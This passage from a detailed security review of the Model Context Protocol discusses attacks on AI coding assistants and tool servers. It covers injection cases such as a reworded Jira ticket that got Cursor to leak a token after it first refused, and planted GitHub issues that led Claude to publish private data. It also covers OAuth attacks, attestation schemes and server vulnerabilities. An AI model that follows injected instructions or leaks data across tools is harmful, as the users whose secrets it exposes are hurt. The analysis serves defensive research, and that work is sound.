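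Rostamzadeh and colleagues attribute such attacks to the lack of a same-origin policy in MCP. Web browsers use this policy to stop a script on one website from reading another site's pages. Hosts would find a similar policy hard to adopt, because an assistant that fixes bugs has to combine text from the tracker with the developer's files.

### Disclosed cases

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a test that closely resembles the running example. A researcher connected Cursor, the coding assistant, to the issue tracker Jira. Some companies automatically copy support emails into Jira, so an outsider may be able to plant text there by sending an email. Cursor refused the researcher's first attempt to extract secrets, but leaked a login token from the project after the researcher reworded the ticket. It also refused several attempts to obtain dummy cloud credentials stored outside the project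 before one attempt worked. Cursor still needed approval to send those credentials, because the researcher had turned off automatic execution for that test.

Cursor's developers called this a known issue and advised users to connect only servers that access trusted content, which would rule out most issue trackers.

The best-known disclosure involved only one server. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack through the official server of the code-hosting service GitHub. The researchers planted instructions in an issue in a public repository, then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the repository's issues. The model read the demonstration user's private repositories and copied details from them, including the user's salary and plans to move to South America, into a public pull request (a proposed code change). By default, Claude Desktop asks the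 user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to always allow tool calls.

Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub can't fix this by patching its server, since the server's code had no flaw. In August of that year, however, GitHub (2025) announced that it would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This would stop some leaks, but a scanner for credentials presumably wouldn't recognise a salary. Invariant Labs recommends giving the assistant access only to the repositories it needs and restricting each session to one repository. Separating servers from one another would not have helped, because the public issue and the private data came through the same server.

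An earlier demonstration by Invariant Labs did involve two servers, a trusted one for WhatsApp and a malicious one, both connected to the same assistant. After the user had approved the malicious server's harmless-looking tool, the server replaced it with one whose text changed how the model used WhatsApp. The assistant then sent the user's message history out through WhatsApp. The model never had to call the malicious tool, so a company that monitored only calls to the unfamiliar server would have missed the theft.

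Servers can also affect each other through shared files. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server* reports that the Git server could turn any folder into a code repository. A repository's settings can make Git run commands. If the assistant also had a tool that could write those settings, an attacker could use prompt injection to run code on the user's machine.

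The Git server was unsafe even alone, although TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* quotes Cyata as saying that each server "might look safe in isolation". An attacker could use the Git server to delete files without a file server. Anthropic fixed the flaws in December 2025, and TechRadar found no evidence that anyone had exploited them. Fixing one server was enough to break this chain, whereas the GitHub attack used only software that worked as intended.

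### The same tools with and without MCP

The disclosed cases show that text from one source can misdirect another tool, but they don't show whether MCP makes this more likely than other ways of connecting tools. Maloyan and Namiot ran an experiment on this.

The researchers tested 847 attack scenarios on three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They adapted 312 scenarios from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, two existing benchmarks of attacks on agents, and wrote 137 new ones for sampling and cross-server attacks. Four of their servers handled files, Git repositories, databases and messages, and a fifth was adversarial. For the baseline, they connected equivalent tools as direct function calls, without MCP. They report using the same injected text and prompting strategy in both conditions, and they matched the network delays.

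| Attack type | Without MCP | With MCP | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection through a resource | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| Spread across servers | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Sampling | No equivalent | 67.2% | – |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

The overall attack success rate doubled, and the rate across servers more than tripled. Sampling attacks succeeded in 58.3 per cent of cases against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 71.4 per cent against GPT-4o and 72.1 per cent against Llama.

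The paper's abstract gives the increase as 23 to 41 per cent, but these figures are percentage points, and the range omits the smallest increase, 16.6 points for injection through a resource.

The overall figures are also slightly inconsistent with the rows above them. The baseline of 26.4 per cent is the plain average of its three rows, but the same average with MCP is 53.7 per cent, not the reported 52.8. Weighting the rows doesn't explain the difference, because any mix of the three attack types that gives 26.4 per cent without MCP gives at least 53.4 per cent with it, and including sampling would raise that further. Either the two totals summarise different mixes of attacks or one of the figures is wrong.

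### What the comparison isolates

Directly connected tools also share one context. If an application connects a bug tracker and a file reader as ordinary functions, the model reads the bug report and can call the file reader, just as it can with MCP. Under MCP, the model receives only the text and tool definitions that the host builds from the protocol messages. If these were identical to the text and definitions in the direct setup, the model would produce the same calls apart from random variation.

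The MCP condition must therefore have differed in the text the model received, the tools available to it, or what the software did with its output. Maloyan and Namiot attribute the largest gap to MCP's lack of isolation boundaries, but from their description, the baseline had none either. They found that delays didn't significantly affect how often models refused. They don't report comparing the full text that reached the model in each condition, which would be the most direct way to find the cause.

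The cross-server row is especially hard to interpret. The baseline had no servers, so an attack "across servers" presumably went from one function's output to another function. It's unclear why such attacks were the least successful of the three types without MCP but the most successful with it. The wrappers built for the experiment may have presented tools or results in a way that made the injected text more persuasive. If so, developers could fix the problem in the host without changing the protocol.

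*Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller effect on the model and the opposite result overall. The study ran 3,250 attack scenarios on seven models. Overall, 73.5 per cent of attacks succeeded with direct function calling and 62.59 per cent with MCP. Attacks aimed at the model, such as prompt injection, succeeded more often with MCP (68.28 per cent) than with function calling (59 per cent). For attacks on the surrounding software, such as malformed arguments, the rates were about 88 per cent with function calling and 57 per cent with MCP.

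Gasmi and colleagues' figures also have problems. For example, the paper gives the success rate of simple attacks on MCP as 60 per cent in one place and 38.7 per cent in another. Still, both studies found that models were more vulnerable in the MCP set-ups. This gives some reason to suspect that typical MCP software exposes models to attack more, but the studies don't establish how large the effect is or that the protocol causes it.

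### From one server to five

Maloyan and Namiot also varied the number of connected servers, with one under the attacker's control each time. The "spread" column shows how often the attack also compromised another server's operation. The last column shows what the success rates would be if each added server made one in five of the remaining failed attacks succeed. These figures aren't from their paper.

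| Servers | Attack success rate | Spread | One-in-five rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | – | 47.8% |
| 2 | 58.4% | 34.2% | 58.2% |
| 3 | 67.1% | 51.8% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 78.3% | 72.4% | 78.6% |

The rule fits the four data points very closely, but so few points can't rule out other explanations. One would expect this pattern if each server simply gave the attacker another opportunity, for example by adding tools to misuse. Direct function calls might produce the same increase, but Maloyan and Namiot don't report testing them, or testing a single server with as many tools as the five had together. The result is therefore a good reason to disconnect servers that a task doesn't need, but it isn't evidence against MCP in particular.

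The 78.3 per cent figure has since spread without this context. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, attributes it to Unit 42 and says it is what happens "at realistic scale". The number and the set-up match Maloyan and Namiot's, so the attribution is probably a mistake. The figure applies when one of the five servers is already hostile and the model dates from 2024, so it isn't the chance that an ordinary company with five servers suffers an attack.

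### What isolation costs

MCP's design principles also call for servers that people can combine easily, which conflicts with keeping them apart. Maloyan and Namiot measured the trade-off by running cross-server attacks and ordinary tasks under three rules:

| Rule for data moving between servers | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Ask the user first | 31.7% | 87.4% |
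| Never allow it | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Asking the user before allowing a flow cut the attack success rate by 29.6 points and task completion by 6.8. Banning all flows cut the attack success rate by another 23 points and task completion by another 25.6. For most users, asking seems the better choice. A company might reasonably prefer the ban for an assistant that handles medical records and rarely needs two servers at once.

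AttestMCP, Maloyan and Namiot's proposed extension to the protocol, adds signed certificates and asks the user by default. But their evaluation uses the strict rule's 8.7 per cent for cross-server attacks, not the default's 31.7 per cent. With the default figure, the plain average across the four attack types would be about 19 per cent instead of 13. Readers therefore shouldn't combine the paper's headline rate of 12.4 per cent with its 87.4 per cent task completion, because the two seem to describe different settings.

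The 31.7 per cent rate also depends on users reading every request carefully, and Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that many won't. If users read half the requests and approved the rest without looking, the rate would be about 46.5 per cent, halfway between 31.7 and 61.3. In a separate test, the rate fell to 47.2 per cent when the system prompt included one sentence telling the model not to pass data between servers without confirmation. A consent dialog may therefore be no more effective than that sentence if users read only half the requests.

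### Consent, separate contexts and tracking

The host can ask for consent only if it detects that data is about to move between servers. It can easily detect an exact copy of a file in the arguments to `post_comment`, but not a summary or an encoded version. The host could instead treat everything the model sends to the tracker after reading a private file as if it might contain private data. The developer would then get more consent requests, most of them about harmless comments.

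A host can also keep the servers' text in *separate contexts*. One copy of the model reads the bug report without access to the file tools, and another works on the files without seeing the report. The protection depends on what the first copy can pass to the second. If it can only choose a file name from a fixed list, malicious text can at worst cause a wrong choice. A free-form summary may include the attacker's instruction, as happened in Unit 42's sampling experiment. Running the servers in separate processes isn't enough, since the host may still merge their text in one context.

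The third approach is to track where data came from. In *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026), the host labels everything a tool returns with the trust domain of that tool's server. Before each new call, the host checks the labels on the arguments, and it sends data *x* to server *d* only if label(*x*) ≤ clearance(*d*). In the running example, the private file's label would be higher than a public issue tracker's clearance, so the host would block the comment regardless of what the bug report contained.

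*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes two systems of this kind. CaMeL separates the agent's sequence of actions from the data it handles, which limits how outside text can influence what the agent does next. Fides uses confidentiality labels for data that must not leak and integrity labels for data that must not influence sensitive actions.

Tracking gets harder once data has passed through the model, because any part of its output may depend on anything in its context. The formal framework would flag cases where one server's data influences a request to another without authorisation. Someone still has to decide which influences to authorise, since some are necessary for the task. To fix issue 412, for example, the assistant has to use the bug report from one server to determine which file to request from another.

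The host also needs reliable labels. It can identify which server sent each reply, but a single label for everything a server sends would be too coarse for GitHub's server, which returns both public issues and private code. According to *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026), clients can't reliably get the necessary labels from MCP, because its annotations are minimal and optional. The paper proposes requiring servers to label what a tool can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. As with today's annotations, a company could rely on these labels only if it trusts the server.

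GitHub and OpenAI staff have drafted a proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but the charter of the MCP group on annotations leaves open whether tool responses should include annotations at all.

Even labels applied honestly can miss data that a tool has kept from an earlier call. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a text-recognition tool that secretly stored a salary sheet and later added it to a request that was supposed to contain only an invoice. The request went to an address the tool was allowed to contact. MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that restricts a tool's access to files and network addresses, missed this in all three trials, although in its strongest configuration it blocked every attempt to contact a forbidden address. Labels based on the current call would also miss the salary sheet, because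 that call involved only the invoice.

Aun and colleagues address this by running each call in a fresh copy of the tool that has never held user data. If a call involves data that some recipients may not see, the system runs several copies and gives each only what its recipients may see. They detected no unauthorised disclosure in 153 attack runs, but detected it in 5.9 to 74.5 per cent of runs under the other defences they tested. Calls that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds. The prototype runs Python servers on Linux, so it could protect the developer's file server if that were written in Python. It couldn't protect the issue tracker, because the tracker's company controls that software.

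### Tools that are safe alone and unsafe in sequence

Separating servers also does not prevent attacks that combine tools within a single server. Suppose a server has one tool that runs commands, except those on a list of dangerous ones, and another that writes files. An attacker can use the second tool to write a forbidden command into a script, then use the first to run the script. The forbidden command is not blocked because the first tool checks only the command that starts the script.

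In *Agent Smith in Action* (November 2026), Zha, Li and colleagues searched 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools for such chains. Their program, SCAN-MCP, uses a language model to identify what each tool reads and affects, and whether one tool's output could feed another. Fixed rules then remove implausible chains. SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports of possible vulnerabilities, of which 8,422 (31 per cent) involved a chain of two to four tools.

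Those candidates were unconfirmed, so the researchers tried to reproduce all 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers. They confirmed 105 of 130 single-tool reports and 19 of 20 chains. They then tried to get the same effect as each confirmed chain using only its last tool, and failed all 19 times. This is good evidence that the earlier steps mattered and that a reviewer who tested only the last tool would have missed the problem.

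The sample is less informative about how common such chains are. The 19 confirmed chains came from only nine servers. Servers with 50 or more tools produced 30.9 per cent of the chain reports in the full collection but none in the sample, so SCAN-MCP's accuracy on large servers is unknown. SCAN-MCP also misses real chains. When the researchers turned off some of its filters, they confirmed 27 chains in the sample instead of 19, but had to check 96 reports instead of 20.

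One of the confirmed chains was in a widely used server that lets an assistant operate a web browser. An attacker could send a private file to a malicious website by combining the server's tools for opening a page, clicking and uploading a file. The server's developers first told Zha and colleagues that the report was outside the project's security scope, but about two weeks later they fixed how the server handles uploaded files.

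SCAN-MCP examines each server separately, so it would not have found the Git and file-server combination. There are also many more possible combinations across servers than within them. With five servers of ten tools each, 2,000 of the 2,450 ordered pairs of tools involve two different servers. A server's developer can't test these pairs in advance without knowing what else each user will connect, so whoever configures the host has to test them.

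## Who the server is and what it may do

A developer about to connect the issue tracker might want to know whether the address belongs to the tracker company, which user the tracker will identify them as, what the assistant's requests may do there, and whether the tracker behaves well. People often confuse these questions and call a server "authenticated" or "trusted" after answering only one.

| Question | Remote server, such as the issue tracker | Local server, such as the file server |
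|---|---|---|
| Is this the server I meant? | HTTPS confirms the address, but not that the developer chose the right one | The host runs whatever program its configuration names |
| Who is the user? | A login answers this, if the server requires one | Whoever is using the computer account |
| What may this request do? | Whatever the token's scopes and the server's own rules allow | Whatever the computer account and any stored credentials allow |
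| Is the server well behaved? | No answer | No answer |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specifies only the login and the scopes. The charter of its authorization group leaves server identity, provenance and trust signalling to the groups that work on the public registry and on "server cards". It also leaves it to the host to decide how to log in its own users.

### Logging in, step by step

MCP's login uses OAuth, which has four roles. The developer is the *resource owner*, whose data and permissions the client will use. The MCP client in the assistant is the *OAuth client*, and the issue tracker is the *resource server*. An *authorization server*, or login service, logs the developer in and issues an *access token*, a string that the client presents with each request. The tracker company may run the login service itself or rely on someone else's, such as the one the developer's employer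 uses.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the sequence for an assistant that has never used the tracker before:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The tracker refuses it with status 401 and points to a file that names its login service.
2. The client fetches this file, then the login service's description of its own addresses and features.
3. The client obtains an ID that the login service will accept.
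4. The client makes up a one-time secret and opens the developer's browser at the login service. The browser's request includes a fingerprint of the secret and the tracker's address.
5. The developer logs in and approves. The login service sends the browser back to the client with a code.
6. The client checks which login service the code came from, then exchanges the code and the secret for an access token.
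7. The client repeats its original request with the token. The tracker checks that the token is valid and meant for the tracker, and does so again on every later request.

The one-time secret, part of a technique called PKCE, makes the code useless to anyone who intercepts it. The tracker's address in step 4 lets the login service mark the token for use at the tracker only, which is called *audience binding*. Without audience binding, a malicious server that received the developer's token could try it at any other server that trusts the same login service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that audience binding works only if the login service supports it. The client has to send the address whether or not the login service does, and the tracker has to reject any token that it can't verify was issued for it.

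Steps 1 and 2 also let a malicious server choose addresses for the client to fetch before anyone has logged in. If the host runs inside a company network, the server could choose addresses that outsiders can't reach. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore recommends that clients refuse private network addresses during this exchange.

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) points out that OAuth records the user's consent once, but an agent may act on it hundreds of calls later. Every authorization check therefore succeeds even when a malicious bug report leads the agent to post a private file.

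### Scopes that accumulate

The client normally requests the scopes listed in the tracker's first refusal. If none are listed there, it requests every scope the tracker lists as supported. Least privilege therefore depends heavily on the server's developer. The official security guidance lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake, because anyone who steals one token can then do everything those scopes allow.

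If a later call needs more permission, the tracker returns status 403 with the missing scope, and a client acting for a user SHOULD request a new token. Under the July 2026 rules, the new request also includes the scopes the client requested before, so that the developer doesn't lose them. Permissions therefore tend to accumulate. After a few months, a token may cover everything the developer has ever approved at the tracker, unless the host sometimes starts again from a small set of scopes.

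Prompt injection can set off such a request too. For example, a bug report might lead the model to call `delete_project`, which the current token doesn't allow. The client may then open the login service's genuine approval page. The developer would be more likely to refuse if the host first showed which tool call had caused the request.

### Why a login is optional

Authorization is optional in MCP. One likely reason is that a server that only searches public documentation doesn't need to tell its users apart. But the same rule covers servers with private data, so a company can't assume a server has a login just because it supports MCP.

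Local servers aren't meant to use this login, because they already run with the developer's permissions, which an access token couldn't remove. The credentials they read from their environment are often API keys. These commonly work for every request until someone replaces them, whereas OAuth tokens can be short-lived and limited to certain requests.

For a local server, the important decision therefore comes before the program starts. The security guidance requires any host with one-click installation to show the user the full, exact command and get their approval. It also recommends running the program in a sandbox with few privileges, the only one of these measures that still helps if the user approves the wrong program.

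### The confused deputy in a proxy

Some MCP servers are proxies for a service that doesn't support MCP. Suppose one connects AI assistants to a calendar service. The proxy uses the same ID with the calendar's login service, whichever assistant is using it. After the developer approves the proxy once, the login service stores a cookie in the browser so that the developer doesn't have to approve it again.

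The Model Context Protocol's guidance describes how an attacker can exploit this cookie. The attacker registers a client with the proxy and gets the developer to open a login link for it. The calendar's login service recognises the proxy and the cookie, and skips its consent page. The proxy sends a code to the attacker's client, which gives the attacker the developer's access to the calendar. The proxy is a confused deputy because it lets the attacker's client use an approval that the developer gave for a different assistant. The attack doesn't involve a language model, so a model that resists prompt injection wouldn't prevent it.

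The attack requires a shared ID, open registration, a consent cookie, and a proxy that doesn't request consent itself. The proxy's operator can always remove the last condition, and the guidance requires operators to do so. Before contacting the calendar's login service, the proxy must get the user's consent for this particular client to use the calendar. Its consent page must show the client's name, the permissions requested, and the address that will receive the code.

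### Passing tokens through

A proxy's developer could avoid some of this work by accepting a calendar token from the client and forwarding it to the calendar service. This is *token passthrough*, and MCP forbids it. A server MUST NOT accept a token that the login service issued for something else, and MUST NOT forward the client's token to another service. The proxy has to obtain its own token to call the calendar service.

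With passthrough, the calendar's logs may show the proxy's requests as coming from someone else, which makes an incident hard to investigate. Rate limits and other controls that depend on who a token was meant for may stop working. An attacker could also use a stolen token to extract data through the proxy, or use a token taken from one service to access another.

The ban keeps tokens separate but doesn't limit what each one permits. A developer might give the assistant read-only access to the proxy while the proxy's own calendar token permits deletion. The proxy's code then has to enforce the read-only limit. The host can't see which token the proxy uses, so it can't check whether the code enforces that limit or whether the operator obeys the ban.

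### How the rules tightened

The first revision of the Model Context Protocol left authentication and authorization out of the core specification and let clients and servers agree on their own methods. The maintainers have changed the rules in every revision since.

| Revision | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | No authorization rules |
| 2025-03-26 | OAuth 2.1, with PKCE for all clients |
| 2025-06-18 | Servers must name their login service; clients must name the server a token is for |
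| 2025-11-25 | Client metadata documents recommended; clients must refuse a login service that doesn't advertise PKCE |
| 2026-07-28 | Clients must check who issued a code; stored client credentials tied to one login service; automatic registration deprecated |

In the worked example in the March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the MCP server issued its own tokens, though a separate login service was also possible. A developer who followed the example had to build a login system as well as a tool server. That revision also had no explicit rule that a token must be meant for the server that receives it. The June 2025 revision required servers to publish the location of their login service, which made it easier for a company to use its existing login system.

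Tabata (2026) writes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the latest changes introduce no fundamentally new concepts. They apply established OAuth practice to assistants that use many servers and login services. This is probably an advantage, since security engineers already know how these methods fail. But the changes deal almost entirely with users, clients and tokens, so they add nothing to what the host knows about a server's behaviour.

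### The issuer check

An assistant connected to many servers may deal with many login services, and an attacker may run one of them. In a *mix-up attack*, the attacker gets the client to send them a code issued by an honest login service. The July 2026 revision requires the client to record which login service it expects before it opens the browser. If the reply names an issuer, the client must compare it with the recorded one before sending the code anywhere.

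This lets a client detect a mix-up attack only if the honest login service names itself in its replies, so Dissanayaka's claim that it "slams the door" on such attacks is too strong. Login services SHOULD name themselves, but they don't have to. If a reply names no issuer, the client rejects it only when the login service it expected had advertised that it would include one. In a mix-up attack the client expects the attacker's service, and the attacker can leave that out of the advertisement. The maintainers expect to make naming the issuer mandatory in a later revision.

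Another OAuth remedy is for the client to use a different return address for each login service. The Model Context Protocol proposal for issuer checks rejects this remedy because it doesn't work with client metadata documents.

### Client metadata documents

A login service needs to recognise the assistant requesting access. Under dynamic registration, now deprecated, each assistant signs up automatically with each login service and receives an ID there. With a *client metadata document*, the ID is the web address of a short file where the assistant's developer publishes the application's name and permitted return addresses. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the login service to check that the ID in the file matches the file's address and that the requested return address is on the list. The login service can also accept only applications from web domains it trusts.

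This works less well for desktop applications, which usually receive the code at `localhost`, an address on the user's own computer. Another program on that computer can present the same public ID and wait at the same address. The MCP security rules state that the documents alone can't prevent this. Login services must display the return address's host name, but the developer would see `localhost` for both programs.

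*OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), the standard behind these documents, is still a draft. Version 02 was published about three weeks before the July revision of MCP, which refers to version 00. The move away from dynamic registration has also left a gap in the wording of the proxy rule, which requires consent for each "dynamically registered client". An attacker could presumably publish a metadata document instead of registering, so a proxy should ask for consent then too.

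Client metadata documents help a login service identify the host, but the core protocol gives the host no equivalent way to identify a server's publisher.

### AttestMCP

*Attestation* is a signed statement by a third party about who a server is or what it is allowed to offer. Maloyan and Namiot's AttestMCP combines it with several other defences:

| Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|
| Capability certificate | An authority signs the server's ID, its capabilities and an expiry date |
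| Message authentication | A code computed with a secret key shows that a message came from that server unaltered; a timestamp and a one-time number stop anyone from replaying it |
| Origin tag | The host can tell that a sampling request came from a server and which one sent it |
| Consent across servers | The host asks the user before data moves from one server to another |

Companies that make hosts would run the certificate authorities and recognise one another's certificates. A commercial server's operator would prove control of a web domain, and an open-source developer would do the same for an account at a package library such as npm. The authority would also verify the open-source developer's identity. In an emergency, authorities would withdraw a compromised server's certificate within four hours.

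The sample certificate lists only the capabilities `resources` and `tools`, so it is no more specific about a server's tools than the server's own declaration.

The overall attack success rate in Maloyan and Namiot's experiment fell from 52.8 to 12.4 per cent with AttestMCP. The last column of the table below lists the mechanisms that could plausibly explain each fall. These explanations are inferred from the design and are not results from their paper.

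| Attack type | Plain MCP | AttestMCP | Plausible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection through a resource | 47.8% | 18.4% | Consent, where the attack needs a second server |
| Manipulated tool response | 52.1% | 14.2% | Consent, or refusal of an uncertified server |
| Spread across servers | 61.3% | 8.7% | Limits on data moving between servers |
| Sampling | 67.2% | 11.3% | Origin tags, or refusal of an uncertified server |

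The paper's abstract reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per message, which applies when the host has to validate a certificate from scratch. Once the host has saved the result, the median is 2.4 milliseconds. For 50 messages to one server, the total delay would be roughly an eighth of a second, less than the half-second to two seconds that Maloyan and Namiot give for a single model response. The measurements exclude the time a person takes to answer a consent prompt, which would usually be much longer than any of the cryptography takes.

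### Certificates or consent prompts

Maloyan and Namiot tested all the mechanisms together, so their results can't show how much the certificates contributed. For attacks across servers, the certificates may have contributed nothing, because the 8.7 per cent matches the result of their separate test of a ban on all data flows between servers. If that test ran without certificates, adding certificates and signed messages made no measurable difference to these attacks. If it ran with them, the paper has no measurement of the ban alone.

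The drops in the first two rows are harder to explain. When an honest server returns a document that contains an attack, the server's certificate and message code are both valid. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that AttestMCP doesn't address malicious content from a server with valid credentials, yet the success rate for injection through a resource fell by more than half. Many of these attacks may have needed a second server, so the consent step could have stopped them. Alternatively, the host may have refused the hostile test server because it had no certificate. That would protect users only until an attacker obtained one. Maloyan and Namiot don't specify whether the test server had a certificate.

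Researchers could settle this by giving the hostile server a valid certificate and running the same attacks with neither defence, with certificates only, with consent only, and with both. Until someone does, the fall to 12.4 per cent is evidence for the whole package, assuming users read every prompt carefully, but doesn't show that certificates stop prompt injection.

Adoption is another obstacle. During migration, AttestMCP accepts unsigned servers by default, with a warning. As Maloyan and Namiot point out, if most servers stay unsigned, users will keep that setting and lose the benefit.

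### Attested admission

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, May 2026) proposes giving the host more of the work. It argues that HTTPS confirms which address the host has reached and OAuth confirms what the user may do there, but neither records whether the user's organisation has approved the server as a source of tools. Metere works for Enclawed, whose AI gateway already includes the proposed mechanism.

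The server publishes a small signed document with its identity and a *clearance*, the most sensitive class of data it may handle. Before using any tool, the host checks that:

- the signature is valid and comes from a signer the deployer trusts;
- that signer may vouch for the stated clearance;
- the clearance is high enough for the purpose;
- the document is valid for the server's address, if it lists any addresses.

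The host also keeps a list of permitted tools for each server and refuses all others, even if the server offers them. It records refusals and approvals in a log designed to reveal tampering. Enclawed's stricter edition blocks the connection when a check fails, while the open edition only warns.

Metere had a language model generate attacks on these checks. The host refused all 27,025 distinct tool names that weren't on its list and all 14,378 forged documents. The large totals add little, because the host accepts only exact matches to names on the list and the model didn't have a signing key. The tests are good evidence that the code implements its rules, but they didn't try to misuse a permitted tool, as the malicious bug report does with `post_comment`. A smaller set of tests was more revealing, because it exposed a flaw that let someone reuse a valid document at another address. Metere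 then fixed the flaw.

The motivating case also raises doubts about how much the signed clearance document adds. Metere wanted to use Google's Gmail server without exposing tools that could, for example, delete every message. Google doesn't publish a clearance document, so the host skips that check and relies on a configuration signed by Enclawed. In a live test, the host allowed a Gmail tool on the list of permitted tools and blocked one that wasn't. The list worked without any statement from Google, and a deployer could adopt it today with any server.

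Metere argues that a shared format would still be worthwhile, because a signed document is of little use if each host expects a different format. The proposal's status is unclear. The paper states that Metere has not yet submitted the specification to MCP's maintainers, but its acknowledgements cite a companion proposal numbered 2809 in the MCP repository. MCP's list of changes for July 2026 includes no attestation feature.

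### What a certificate can vouch for

An authority can vouch only for what it knows when it signs. That can include existing text, such as a tool's description, if a reviewer has read it and the signature covers its exact wording. ETDI's signed definitions could support this. The common objection that certificates can't show a server's text to be harmless is therefore slightly too broad.

The objection does hold for what tools return. An authority that certifies the tracker in January can't know what a stranger will write in a bug report in March. Even a perfect review of the tracker's code wouldn't help, because the code is supposed to return bug reports accurately. The attack through GitHub's official server worked the same way. A certificate would have correctly identified GitHub, but the assistant would still have read the planted issue.

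Certificates are more useful against impersonation. If hosts had required a certificate for Postmark's web domain, the postmark-mcp package would have failed the check. But AttestMCP would also let an open-source publisher qualify with an npm account, which the package's publisher had. Unless the identity check deterred the publisher, the package would have had a genuine certificate, and users would have had to notice that it didn't name Postmark.

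The certificate would also have stayed valid when the code turned malicious, because the server's identity and capabilities hadn't changed. An authority could have revoked the certificate within four hours of learning about the theft, but the public database entry appeared nine days after the malicious version.

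## Flaws inherited from server software and its deployment

A valid certificate and a correct login don't protect against bugs in the server's code. Tool servers are ordinary programs that run commands, query databases and fetch web pages, and they have the same kinds of bugs as other software. MCP makes these bugs easier to reach because a model writes the arguments for each tool call, possibly after reading text from an untrusted source.

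### Old faults with a new way in

Most of these flaws are what researchers call *taint-style* vulnerabilities, in which a program takes text from outside and passes it to a sensitive operation without checking it.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | Part of an argument runs as an operating-system command | Call a library function instead of building a command from text |
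| SQL injection | Part of an argument changes a database query | Send the query and the values separately |
| Path traversal | A file name leads out of the permitted folder | Work out the real location, then check it |
| Server-side request forgery (SSRF) | The server fetches an address that the caller couldn't reach directly | Restrict where the server may connect |

A command-line program that runs whatever its user types isn't vulnerable, because the user could run those commands anyway. If a developer wraps the same program as a tool server, text in a stranger's bug report may lead the model to pass it a dangerous argument. Even the file server, which has no network address, can receive input from outside the laptop this way.

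A tool's schema usually gives little protection against malicious input. It may require a file name to be a string, for example, but that doesn't rule out a malicious file name. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate their inputs, but developers have to work out which checks each tool needs.

Anthropic's official Git server had two such faults besides the one that let it turn any folder into a repository. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) explains that the server passed some arguments straight to Git's command line, where an attacker could use them to run other commands. It also didn't properly check requested paths against the setting meant to restrict it to one repository. Anthropic fixed both faults in December 2025.

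### What the vulnerability datasets count

He and colleagues searched the public CVE list, which numbers each disclosed vulnerability, and kept 24 flaws in MCP software. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers only flaws in servers, with 35 from the US National Vulnerability Database, which uses the same numbers, and 18 from problem reports on GitHub. Both searches ended in February 2026.

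| Type of flaw | Shi and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 27 | 7 |
| Path traversal | 9 | 5 |
| Unauthorized access | 6 | 2 |
| DNS rebinding | 4 | 2 |
| Server-side request forgery | 3 | 0 |
| Other code injection or remote code execution | 2 | 4 |
| SQL injection | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 53 | 24 |

Command injection is the most common flaw in both datasets, followed by path traversal. Taint-style flaws account for 43 of Shi and colleagues' 53 cases (81 per cent), and tool calls trigger 40 of the 53.

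The totals do not reliably measure how many flaws exist. The two searches returned 116 and 119 records, but one team kept 35 server flaws, while He and colleagues kept 11, along with eight flaws in clients and five in SDKs. He and colleagues had 36 records left after discarding those about unrelated things called MCP, so the two teams may have examined much the same flaws but applied different rules about which to keep and which to count as server flaws.

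He et al. rate 21 of the 24 flaws they examine as high or critical in severity. Researchers are probably more likely to request a CVE number for a serious flaw, so this doesn't show that most flaws in MCP software are serious.

They also attribute the pattern to missing security requirements in the specification and say changing it would be the most scalable remedy. Their labels give limited support for this. They found poor input validation in 18 cases, poor access control in four, and a gap in the protocol in three, with some cases counted more than once. A stricter specification might have prevented the DNS rebinding cases, but a rule that servers must validate inputs already exists, and developers broke it.

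### How long the fixes took

Shi and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed 41 of the 53 flaws, after an average of 37.3 days. The other 12 had been public for an average of 92.3 days when the study ended. If maintainers had fixed those 12 that day, the average for all 53 would have been about 50 days, so the true average must be higher.

The figures measure time from the first public report of a flaw. If a researcher reported the flaw privately and waited for a fix before publishing, they exclude the time maintainers spent on that fix. The figures therefore reflect how long users faced a publicly known flaw better than how quickly maintainers work.

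The 41 fixes changed an average of 204 lines of code each, and four left the flaw exploitable. One difficult case was Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to plain formatted text. Its tool originally checked only that the caller had supplied an address. A patch limited the tool to ordinary web addresses outside private networks, but a user pointed out that attackers could still get around the new check.

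### Asking the model to compensate

Since fixes are slow, Shi and colleagues tried to make the model refuse dangerous calls to servers that still had the flaws. Their system, SpellSmith, adds a warning to each risky tool's description and has the model reconsider each call before making it. They tested it on OpenAI's GPT-4o with 792 malicious prompts. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

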